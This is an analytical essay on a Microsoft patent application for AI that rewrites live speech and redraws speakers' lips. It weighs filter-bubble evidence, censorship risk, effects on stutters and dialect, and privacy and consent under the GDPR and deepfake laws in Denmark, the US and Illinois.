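The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the worry that personalised recommendations trap people among views they already hold. Researchers have since tested this mainly on news and social media, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. It cites a 2015 analysis in which Facebook's ranking software reduced people's exposure to opposing political views by only 5–8%, less than their own choices did. It also cites a 2016 study in which people who reached news through search engines and social media were more divided by ideology, but some of them also saw more opposing views.

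A large field experiment during the 2020 US election campaign found even less. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut material from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 Facebook users, and found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party and their belief in false claims.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) suggests the opposite. An experiment with human participants compared a ranking that was the same for everyone with one that was fully personalised and also strongly rewarded active engagement. Under the second ranking, what people consumed became more extreme on every topic, although the increase for climate change wasn't statistically significant. Polarisation rose on every topic except gender. Because the rankings differed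 in both personalisation and engagement rewards, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from personalisation alone. The experiment also measured what people consumed, which can change without their beliefs changing.

These results suggest that personalisation can shift what people see, but that its effect on their opinions is often small and depends on the design. All of this research concerns software that chooses which items people see, not software that changes the words inside them, so it is only indirect evidence about Microsoft's idea.

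*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to expect stronger effects from newer systems. A recommender only helps people find material, whereas a personalised language model also analyses and summarises it for them. The paper warns that if everyone used a differently personalised system, "shared reality and common knowledge may erode". It argues this without measuring it, but the argument applies quite directly to software that rewrites a speech as it arrives.

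Even so, word replacement seems a weak way to build an information bubble. Someone who filters the slang out of a speech by a politician they dislike still hears the politician's arguments, and the software would have to remove whole passages to keep those out. The shortened speeches that Callaghan and Kumar propose could do that if the software chose the passages to suit each viewer, though there is no report that it would. The loss of a common version is a more serious concern because it doesn't depend on any of this research, and even two viewers with the same politics can hear different figures.

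### The case for letting viewers choose

One reply is that nobody has to use the filter. People already choose their subtitles and news sources, and a viewer who dislikes "um" harms nobody by removing it. This reply fails if an employer or broadcaster sets the filter for the viewer.

Giving people control seems to help them notice what software is doing. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) built a political news recommender that showed readers the interests it had inferred from their behaviour and let them ask for more of a topic or political stance. Compared with a traditional interface, it helped people realise they were in a filter bubble. The effects on what they read varied with their preferences, so awareness didn't lead everyone to read more varied news.

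Letting viewers choose whether to filter a speech also does less for common knowledge than it does for the viewers who choose. If I filter a speech, that changes what other people can assume I heard, and they may not know I filtered it. Before quoting a minister's figure to a friend, even a viewer who never uses the software would have to wonder whether the friend had heard the same one.

Better access is a stronger reply, particularly for translation. A viewer who speaks no English can follow very little of an English speech, so translating it can widen the group of people able to discuss it together. Conventional dubbing can't do this for most events. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft wants to let you dub videos using your own voice* quotes an earlier Microsoft patent filing that calls the traditional process "very costly and time consuming".

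In marketing material about its partner D-ID, Microsoft already promotes real-time translation with matching lip movements, as well as AI avatars that translate into sign language for deaf and hard-of-hearing users.

A broadcaster could, however, make one AI translation into French and send it to everyone who wanted it, rather than leave each phone to translate the speech for itself. If each phone made its own translation, two French viewers might hear "we plan to" and "we promise to" for the same English phrase. A shared translation would give French viewers the same access and still let them quote the speech to one another.

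Filters for a speaker's own language could also have publicly known limits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* favours "bounded personalization", citing the risks of both unlimited tailoring and giving everyone the same system. For live speech, a sensible boundary would let viewers remove "um" but leave figures, names and words such as "not" unchanged. All viewers would then hear the minister say £40 million, even if they disagreed about how fluent the minister was.

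## Censorship and who decides which words are changed

Someone would have to decide which words a filter could change if it were to remove "um" but leave figures alone. Microsoft's list runs from hesitation sounds to anything "inappropriate", so whoever applied it would have a lot of discretion.

### From "um" to "inappropriate"

Harrison Dupré quoted most of the categories from the application, and Mark added examples such as "gonna" and "ain't". The table orders them roughly by how much judgement each requires.

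| Category | Examples | What the software has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Filler words | "Um", "uh", "you know" | Whether the word carries any meaning |
| Stutters, mumbled and mispronounced words | A repeated first syllable | Which word the speaker was trying to say |
| Slang and regional expressions | "Gonna", "ain't", "y'all", "bite the bullet" | Whether another phrase means the same, and whether this viewer needs it |
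| Personal words and phrases | Coined terms | What the speaker means by a term that others don't use |
| Misused and misspoken words | "Million" for "billion" | What the speaker meant to say |
| Offensive, insensitive and inappropriate words | Slurs, swearing, a tasteless joke | What this viewer shouldn't hear on this occasion |

Even filler words take some judgement to identify. "You know" is padding in "it was, you know, late" but not in "you know the answer", though current software should usually get this right. Coined terms are harder, because a speaker who introduces one, as someone once did with "filter bubble", usually wants the audience to hear it.

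Software can use a list to find many of the offensive words covered by the last row, but whether a word is insensitive depends on who says it to whom, and whether it is inappropriate depends on the occasion. "Queer" is an insult to some older listeners, a description that many younger people choose for themselves, and part of the name of a university subject. A historian may have to read out a slur because it appears in the evidence. A list can't settle such cases, so the AI agent would have to apply somebody's standards of taste.

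Microsoft's existing audio tools mostly avoid this problem. A Microsoft support page for Teams lists AI features that cancel echo, suppress background noise, reduce reverberation and enhance distorted speech. These change the sound quality but not the speaker's choice of words. According to Mark, the new patent application also covers background noise and audio feedback, so one system could remove both unwanted noise and opinions that someone considers insensitive.

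### Correcting what a speaker asserts

Patentlyze and Mark report that the system could search the internet to check facts and update information. It would then change a speaker's assertions as well as their wording. The part of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes doesn't mention facts, but Sims at TechSpot thinks the claim could support fact-checking.

A slip of the tongue is the easiest case. The system could compare live speech with an existing script. If a minister says £40 million where the script has £30 million, the script is good evidence of what the minister meant to say. But speakers also depart from their scripts on purpose, and the software could easily mistake a last-minute change of policy for a slip.

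A web search is least reliable for news, and many live events are held to announce news. Suppose a central bank cuts its interest rate from 4.25% to 4%, and its governor reads out the new rate. Nearly every page the software finds will still give 4.25%, so a fact-checker that relied on those pages would replace the new rate with the old one. The software could also introduce errors into statements about the past. If a lecturer correctly says that astronomers counted nine planets in 1990, changing the number to eight would make the sentence false.

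Correcting a deliberate falsehood causes a different problem. If a candidate says that unemployment has doubled when it has fallen, voters need to know both the true figure and that the candidate got it wrong. Software that replaced the false figure with the true one would hide the error, and it would help the least accurate candidates most.

A caption could give the correct figure without changing the speech, and a second voice could read the caption to people who can't see it. For most viewers, replacing the words has no obvious advantage over a caption.

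### Who could set the rules

In the part of claim 1 that Patentlyze quotes, the AI agent relies on a set of parameters and a user's profile. The user is the viewer, because the system presents the edited recording to that user in the application's summary, reproduced on Justia. But someone else could write the profile, and a third party could choose the parameters.

Even viewers who fill in their own profiles may not be choosing the edits, because details such as age, location and religion don't specify which words to change. If the software changed a joke about priests because of a viewer's religion, the edit would be based on an assumption about what people of that religion dislike.

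For finished recordings, the summary refers to the profile of "an intended audience". The producer or distributor would presumably write this profile, since there is no audience yet to write it.

At least seven kinds of people and organisations could set the rules:

- **Viewers** could choose categories for themselves, such as swearing or slang.
- **Parents** could enter a child's age or block particular words.
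- **Employers** could configure phones or glasses that they supply to staff.
- **Broadcasters** could choose one set of parameters for a whole programme.
- **Platforms** could apply their own content rules to every stream they carry.
- **Device makers** could supply the word lists and the default settings.
- **Governments** could require any of the others to change particular words.

The quoted claim doesn't specify which of them decides. This is normal drafting, since naming one would let a competitor avoid the patent by giving the decision to another. The claim also doesn't specify what happens if the parameters and the profile conflict, for instance if a platform bans a word that an adult viewer is happy to hear.

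Device makers already classify words. In *I Dumped Apple's Fucking Word List*, Helge Sverre (2026) extracted the ratings from the dictionary built into Macs, which covers 199,000 English words. Apple can mark a word as vulgar, offensive or sensitive and give it up to eleven topic labels, including religion and politics. A related file is designed to record which swear words a person types, so that autocorrect stops changing them. Sverre found no public tool for reading the ratings and had to use private functions in Apple's software.

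A speech filter would need ratings like those in Apple's dictionary, and if they came with the device, few users would know what was in them. Apple's dictionary doesn't rewrite speech, and nothing connects it to Microsoft's proposal.

### When filtering is censorship

Censorship usually means that someone with power over a means of communication suppresses speech to keep other people from hearing it. An adult who filters the swearing out of a comedy stream isn't censoring anyone in this sense, because the rest of the audience still hears the comedian and the viewer can turn the filter off. Harrison Dupré's worry about viewers who avoid what they don't want to hear may be justified, but it concerns people's own choices.

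IBTimes UK listed censorship among the questions the application raises. That is a strong word if viewers would set the filter themselves, as InternetUA and bdnews24's *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* assumed.

The term "censorship" fits better when someone other than the listener sets the filter. Most societies accept that parents may filter what their children watch. Employers have a weaker case. If a company supplied glasses for a staff meeting, and its settings changed a union representative's "strike" to "delay", the staff would not have chosen the edit and might never learn of it. That would be censorship even if no government were involved. The clearest case would be a government ordering every platform to make the same change.

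A viewer could turn off a filter that was on by default, but many people never change their settings, and someone who doesn't know that a word has changed has no reason to look for the switch. It would be fair to call the filter the viewer's choice only if the viewer had turned it on and could find out what it would change.

### The broadcast delay and Microsoft's 2008 patent

American broadcasters have long delayed live broadcasts slightly so they can censor speech. ABC News' *Microsoft’s New ‘What the @#%$*’ Censorship Patent* describes a seven-second delay in which television staff can bleep a word, and most radio talk shows delay their callers for the same reason. Broadcasters decide which words to bleep under government rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can fine stations for indecent language on broadcast radio and television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

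Microsoft obtained a patent on automatically censoring broadcast audio in October 2008, four years after applying. The inventor, Damon Danieli, wanted to avoid paying for a human censor and to cover online games, which have far more voice chats than people could monitor (*Automatic censorship of audio data for broadcast*, 2008). HotHardware's *Microsoft Patents Real-Time Profanity Filter* suggested that the invention might eliminate the broadcast delay. It could have shortened the delay, but some would remain because software can't recognise a word until the speaker has said enough of it.

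When a word is likely enough to match one on a list of undesired words, Danieli's software can lower the volume, delete the word or cover it with a bleep. It can also replace the word with an acceptable one, built from sounds the speaker made earlier. Danieli calls replacement "an even better approach" for certain uses and notes that human censors can't imitate the speaker. MCPmag's *Microsoft Gets Patent on Broadcast Censorship Solution* (2008) also singled out replacement as the feature that went beyond bleeping.

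The probability threshold for a match can depend on the expected audience, the speaker's identity, the time of day and the kind of event. Under Danieli's proposal, the software would be lenient with a sports star in a late-night interview and strict with the announcer on a children's game show. The threshold also falls as a speaker swears more. Suppose it starts at 90% and someone says a harmless word that the software rates as a 70% match for a swear word. The software lets the word through, but if the speaker then swears repeatedly and the threshold falls to 60%, it will censor the same word next time. Danieli accepts such mistakes to catch more swearing.

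All 19 claims in the patent include this rule about speakers who swear often, so they don't cover a censor with a fixed threshold. The coverage made the patent sound much broader. giga.law's *microsoft gets patent for bleeping out words* (2008) summarised it as technology for bleeping out words on a predefined list. Readers of this year's headlines could easily overestimate the scope of the new application in the same way.

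Both giga.law and Shacknews' *Microsoft Patents Real-time Voice Censoring* repeated a suggestion from the technology site Ars Technica that governments could use Danieli's invention against political speech. giga.law gave "Tibet" as an example of a word China might target. The suggestion was technically sound, because software that matches speech against a list can detect "Tibet" as easily as a swear word.

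Simpson reported that online commenters expected people to invent new swear words to fool the program. An AI agent that understands whole sentences would be harder to fool. That would make it more useful to a parent, and also to a government that wanted to suppress a topic people discussed in code.

### Muting a film and rewriting a speech

In the United States, the Family Movie Act of 2005 exempts households from copyright liability for making "limited portions" of a film's sound or picture imperceptible during private viewing, and also exempts the makers of software that does this. A member of the household must direct the filtering, the film must come from an authorised copy, and the software may not create a permanent copy of the altered version. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against VidAngel, a company that sold filtered streams, partly because it streamed from copies it had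 made by breaking the encryption on discs.

The Act's exemption covers making content imperceptible, but Congress excluded adding sound or video over the existing content or in its place. Parents can use software that mutes a swear word, but the exemption wouldn't cover software that changed the word to "darn". Even removing an "um" the way Microsoft proposes would probably fall outside it, because the system draws new frames to hide the join.

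An edit outside the exemption could still be legal if the copyright holder permitted it or a court found it to be fair use. It is also unclear how a rule about authorised copies of films would apply to a live stream. The Act is more useful as evidence that Congress, when it considered home filtering, chose not to exempt edits that add new material.

| Practice | Who decides | What the audience gets instead of the word | Clue that something has changed |
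|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast delay | The broadcaster, under government rules | A bleep or silence | The bleep or gap |
| Family Movie Act | A member of the household | Silence or a skipped scene | The gap, and often a notice |
| Danieli's patent | Not specified | Silence, a bleep, a cut or a new word in the speaker's voice | None if the new word is convincing |
| Microsoft's new application | Not specified in the quoted claim | New words with matching lips | None unless the system reveals the edit |

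The notice in the second row comes from a separate part of the Act. That part protects makers of filtering technology from trademark claims if the technology starts by displaying a notice that the film differs from what its director or copyright holder intended.

Replacing a word can do more harm than muting it. Suppose a speaker says, "This war is a disaster." If a broadcaster bleeps the last word, viewers know that the speaker said something the broadcaster wouldn't transmit, and they may go looking for it. If software changes "disaster" to "challenge" and redraws the speaker's lips to match, viewers hear a complete sentence, and a critic of the government seems to be a cautious supporter.

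Removing a word can be just as misleading if the software hides the cut. Cutting "not" from "I did not take the money" turns a denial into a confession. A bleep would at least show viewers that a word was missing.

### Stutters and dialect

The best argument for filtering how people speak is that some listeners would understand more. "Bite the bullet" makes little sense to someone who learned English from textbooks, and someone with poor hearing may miss a mumbled word. But software can often help without altering the speech. A caption could explain the idiom, and a viewer who read it would know the phrase next time.

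Removing filler words may help less than it seems. The podcast host Jordan Harbinger (2026), in *Valerie Fridland*, introduces a linguist who argues that so-called bad English, including "um" and "like", is older and smarter than people assume. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree reported in 2002 that speakers tend to say "uh" before a short delay and "um" before a longer one, which gives listeners some warning. In a 2007 experiment by Martin Corley and colleagues, people later recognised words better if the speaker had said "er" just before them. The effect was small, and few people would mind losing an "um" that came every few seconds.

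The objection is stronger for stutters, because a stutter is part of how a person speaks and they usually can't stop it at will. About 1% of adults stutter. STAMMA, a British charity for people who stammer, has campaigned for more stammering voices in the media under the slogan "No Diversity Without Disfluency". A filter that removed stutters would undo that work for its users, even if broadcasters put more people who stutter on air.

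Sometimes a stutter matters to what the speaker is saying. In August 2020 Brayden Harrington, a 13-year-old from New Hampshire, addressed the Democratic National Convention by video about having a stutter and how Joe Biden had helped him. Viewers could hear Harrington stutter and keep going. With the stutter removed, they would not have heard the difficulty he was describing.

Some people who stutter might still want such software for a job interview or a talk. They would then be choosing how to present themselves, as people do when they rehearse. But in Microsoft's live system, the edits depend on the viewer's profile, and the coverage doesn't mention any need for the speaker to agree.

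The American company Sanas already sells software that alters call-centre workers' accents as they speak, and Teleperformance, a French call-centre company, began using it for workers in India. Its supporters say that customers understand the workers better and abuse them less. Critics object that it makes the workers adapt to customers' prejudices. Employers also have more say than workers over whether to use it. The software changes only how words sound, so replacing "y'all" or "ain't" would go further.

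People have rewritten speakers' dialects before. Sojourner Truth, a Black campaigner who had escaped slavery in New York, spoke at a women's rights convention in Ohio in 1851. A newspaper reported her speech in standard English a few weeks later. In 1863 Frances Gage, who had chaired the convention, published a version in a Southern dialect, with a repeated question that later editors changed to "Ain't I a woman?" Gage's version became the famous one, although Truth had grown up speaking Dutch and had never lived in the South. Gage admired Truth, but her version gave generations of readers a false idea of how Truth talked.

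Errors in a dialect filter would probably also affect some speakers more than others. In a 2020 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five companies, including Microsoft. The systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Recognition has improved a lot since then, and the gap may have narrowed. If some of it remains, Microsoft's system would misquote Black speakers more often than white ones.

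## Viewers' personal data and speakers' control of their voice and face

A filter that removes a speaker's dialect needs data from the viewer's profile and from the speaker's voice and face. IBTimes UK put privacy first in its summary but didn't specify whose privacy it meant. The difference matters because keeping everything on the viewer's phone would protect the viewer but make it harder for the speaker to find out about the edit.

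### What a profile could hold

Mark's list of the viewers' personal data that might be included is the longest, and it comes from the application's description. Besides the age, languages and location that Patentlyze mentions, it includes ethnicity, cultural background, religion, education level, and samples of speech and video.

The reports don't explain what each item is for, so the uses in the table are guesses, except for translation. The last column applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 9 gives some kinds of personal data extra protection.

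| Item | How it could steer an edit | Protected by Article 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Remove swearing for a child | No |
| Languages | Start a translation | Not usually |
| Location | Replace "y'all" for a viewer in Leeds but not in Texas | Not usually |
| Ethnicity, cultural background | Replace a term that the group might find insulting | Yes, if it reveals ethnic origin |
| Religion | Soften a joke about priests | Yes |
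| Education level | Simplify a technical term | No |
| Speech and video samples | Supply a voice for dubbing, or help the software estimate age | If the system uses them to identify the viewer, or if they reveal something sensitive such as a health condition |

MSPoweruser reported on an earlier Microsoft patent application that proposed dubbing videos in the user's own voice. With a sample of a viewer's speech, the live broadcast system could do the same. A French minister would then speak English in the viewer's voice, which nobody would mistake for the minister's.

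Most of the edits don't require the sensitive data. Removing "um" requires no facts about the viewer, and translation requires only a list of languages. A viewer who doesn't want to hear a particular slur could name it, which would work better than having software guess from their ethnicity. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, so a company would struggle to justify asking for a viewer's religion when a list of words would do.

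### What the edits could reveal

An edit based on a profile carries information about the profile. Suppose 500 people in an audience of 10,000 belong to a certain religion, and the software softens a joke about it for 80% of them and for 2% of everyone else. Then 400 members and 190 other viewers hear the softer joke. If one of those 590 people posts a clip, there is a 68% chance that the person belongs to the religion, compared with 5% for a random member of the audience. (This assumes that members and non-members are equally likely to post.)

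An outsider would need the original speech and some knowledge of the software's rules to draw that conclusion, but whoever runs the software already has both. A company that logged edits over several months would also learn which events a viewer watched, and could probably work out much of the viewer's profile even if parts of it had been left blank.

Other people in the room could also learn about a viewer's private settings. A family watching one television hears the same edits, so parents might discover a teenager's settings the first time the software changed a word they had expected to hear.

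### If the profile stays on the device

Software running on a viewer's phone could read the profile and make the edits without sending either to Microsoft or the broadcaster, while running it in the cloud could let one company hold the profile, the viewing history and the list of changes together.

Some products already process speech on the user's own device. SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026) describes software that changes a speaker's accent on the listener's device and leaves the sound unchanged for everyone else. Voice AI Space's *Voice AI News* (2026) reports that Deepgram has adapted a speech recognition model to run privately on laptops with Qualcomm chips. These products handle only sound, and redrawing a face takes far more computing power.

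Local processing would not fully protect the viewer's personal data. If the software searched the internet for a replacement word, the query could expose both the topic of the speech and the kind of language the viewer avoids. A backup could copy the profile to a server. Anyone with access to the unlocked phone, such as a partner or an employer, could see the viewer's religion in the settings.

If phones prove too slow, a server could do the drawing without receiving the viewer's choices. It would send the original along with an edited version of every passage that anyone might want changed, and the phone would select from these according to the viewer's profile. In the earlier example of the minister's promise, three optional edits would mean three extra short clips. This would work for a handful of standard edits but not for wording that the software generates for one person.

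### What consent would require in the EU

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, among other things. It also covers health data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Of the ten exceptions, explicit consent is the most realistic for an entertainment or business product.

Leaving out the religion field might not be enough to avoid Article 9. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish their partner's name. It held that the name was sensitive data because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a log of softened jokes about priests could count as data about religion.

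Consent is valid only if the viewer gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information to understand it. Explicit consent also requires a clear statement from the viewer, such as ticking an empty box beside "Use my religion to change what speakers say". Accepting general terms of service wouldn't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove it obtained consent.

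The requirement that consent be freely given would cause the most trouble. A company probably couldn't refuse to translate a speech for people who wouldn't state their ethnicity, because translation doesn't require that information. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to an employer's request, so a firm that gave staff glasses with religious profiles would need a different legal exception and might not find one. For children using online services, a parent has to consent until the child reaches an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

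The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities, so it doesn't cover viewers who enter their own religion on their own phones. It's less clear whether the software's maker has duties under the GDPR if it never receives the profile. The maker could argue that it only sold a tool, but a regulator could reply that the maker decided which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

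### The speaker's consent

According to Mark, the software could use samples of the speaker's face and voice to make the shortened version after an event. The speaker has no settings page, and none of the reports mentions asking the speaker's permission. The quoted part of claim 1 doesn't settle whether permission is needed.

Microsoft has previously required permission to copy a person's voice. In 2023 it introduced Personal Voice, a service that copies a voice from a one-minute sample. According to a report on AIPressRoom, the person had to record a statement of "explicit consent", and customers had to agree not to make the voice read "user-generated or open-ended content". Microsoft's proposed live system would choose words to suit each viewer, possibly using an internet search, so its content would be very open-ended.

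A lecturer could record a similar statement before a talk, but a passer-by in a street interview would have no chance to. Agreeing to one kind of edit doesn't imply agreeing to another. The union representative in the earlier example might welcome a Polish translation of "strike" but object strongly to having the word replaced with "delay".

Where the GDPR applies, it gives the speaker some protection, because a recognisable voice and face are personal data. A broadcaster in the EU would need a legal basis for altering them and would have to keep the data accurate. Footage altered to show a minister promising £30 million instead of £40 million is inaccurate data about the minister. National exemptions for journalism could weaken that argument, and the household exemption might remove it altogether if the viewer's phone made the edit.

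### People filmed through AR glasses

AR glasses would have to film a live event to edit what their wearer saw. Speakers on a stage usually expect cameras, but an audience member who asks a question may not, and the people in the row in front of the wearer haven't chosen to be filmed. Only the wearer would get the edited version, so nobody else in the room could notice that the glasses had changed a question.

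Camera glasses often have a small light that shows people they are being recorded, but it doesn't show them that software is changing what the wearer hears them say. Voice AI Space mentions Conversation Focus, a feature of Meta's glasses that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to. As with altered speech, only the wearer hears the difference, but the other person's words stay the same.

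Wearers may not be able to rely on the household exemption. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also covered the public street, because monitoring a public space wasn't a purely household activity. Ryneš's camera stored its footage on a hard disk. A wearer would have a better case if the glasses erased everything after four seconds than if they kept a "ground truth" recording, which would make them much more like Ryneš's camera.

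Event organisers could act sooner than courts. A conference could ban speech-altering glasses or require wearers to turn the feature off, much as theatres already ban filming.

### The law on voice and likeness

Most laws on faked voices and faces target people who publish a fake, so they don't fit private edits well. *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* (McConvey, 2026) describes the Danish proposal as part of efforts by governments worldwide to strengthen people's rights over their faces and voices.

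#### Denmark

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 against sharing lifelike digital imitations of a person's looks and voice without consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) ("Culture minister wants to ban sharing AI copies of people") reports that a main aim is to make platforms remove such imitations quickly. Somebody had turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

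A Danish bill would automatically give citizens intellectual property rights over their likeness and voice, according to World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill*. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) adds that satire, parody and political criticism would remain legal unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered others.

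Stampe hoped the law would take effect at the new year. Olson (2026) already calls it a law in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, but there is no confirmation that parliament has passed it.

The bill concerns sharing, so it probably would not apply to a viewer who filtered a speech on their own phone, but it could apply if the viewer posted a clip of the result. A Danish court would also have to decide whether replacing one word makes genuine footage a "digital imitation".

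#### The NO FAKES bill

American senators reintroduced the NO FAKES bill in April 2025, which would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Its definition of a replica includes real recordings if an edit materially changes the "fundamental character" of the person's performance or appearance. Turning a denial into a confession would very likely meet that test, but removing "um" wouldn't. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

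The bill targets people who make a replica available to the public, so it would not cover private viewing either. It would also cover tools designed mainly to copy specific, identified people without permission, but probably not Microsoft's software, which would work on any speaker.

A cloud service that sent each viewer a different version might argue that no version was public. In 2014 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar copyright argument from Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television. Aereo gave each subscriber a separate antenna and a separate copy of the programme, but the court still treated the streams as public performances. Courts could reason the same way about likenesses.

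#### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the collection of data, whether or not anything is published. A company or individual must get a person's written release before capturing that person's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

Software that imitates a voice often first reduces it to a set of numbers that distinguishes it from other voices, which is close to a voiceprint. Redrawing a mouth may similarly involve mapping the face. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta over "face signatures" that Facebook had made from photographs of people without accounts, because the signatures couldn't identify them. A face map used only to position the lips might fall outside the Act for the same reason.

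Processing the data on the viewer's device would help Microsoft more than it would help the viewer. In 2022 an Illinois court dismissed a claim over Apple's face and fingerprint unlocking because the data stayed on phones that the users controlled. But those users had scanned themselves, whereas a viewer's phone would scan the speaker. The Act's wording covers individuals, so the speaker could in theory sue the viewer.

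| Measure | Status | Private edit on the viewer's device | Edit that a broadcaster sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish bill | Passage unconfirmed | Probably not covered | Probably covered if the result counts as an imitation |
| NO FAKES bill | Before Congress | Not covered | Covered if the edit materially alters the performance and no exception applies |
| Illinois biometric law | In force | Possibly covered | Covered if the software captures a voiceprint or face scan without a release |

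### Whether dubbing and captions are a precedent

Supporters of the idea could reply that speakers already accept dubbing and captions and check few of them in advance. A deaf viewer doesn't ask a politician's permission to turn on captions, and requiring it would be absurd.

Captions, however, are visibly added to the speech and leave it intact. When a caption is wrong, viewers tend to blame the captioner. An interpreter's voice is also recognisably someone else's. YouTube, which TechSpot used as a comparison, labels its AI-dubbed tracks as automatic and lets the channel's owner remove them. Microsoft's system would use the speaker's own voice and lips, so the speaker would be blamed for its mistakes.

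Film provides a closer precedent. The makers of the thriller *Fall* (2022) used AI to replace more than 30 uses of a swear word and redraw the actors' lips, which helped the film get a PG-13 rating. Under the 2023 contract between Hollywood studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, studios generally needed consent to alter a performance digitally, but could adjust an actor's lips and voice for a foreign-language version without asking again. Actors have therefore accepted hidden edits very like those in Microsoft's application, but their union negotiated the terms. They were also paid to perform a script somebody else had written, whereas a minister or a protester speaks for themselves.

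Conference organisers could add similar terms to the release forms that speakers sign, with separate boxes for translation, filler words and changes of wording. The broadcaster could then send the speaker's choices along with the stream. The agreement wouldn't bind the makers of the software on viewers' phones, so the choices would have little effect unless those makers agreed to respect them or a law required it.
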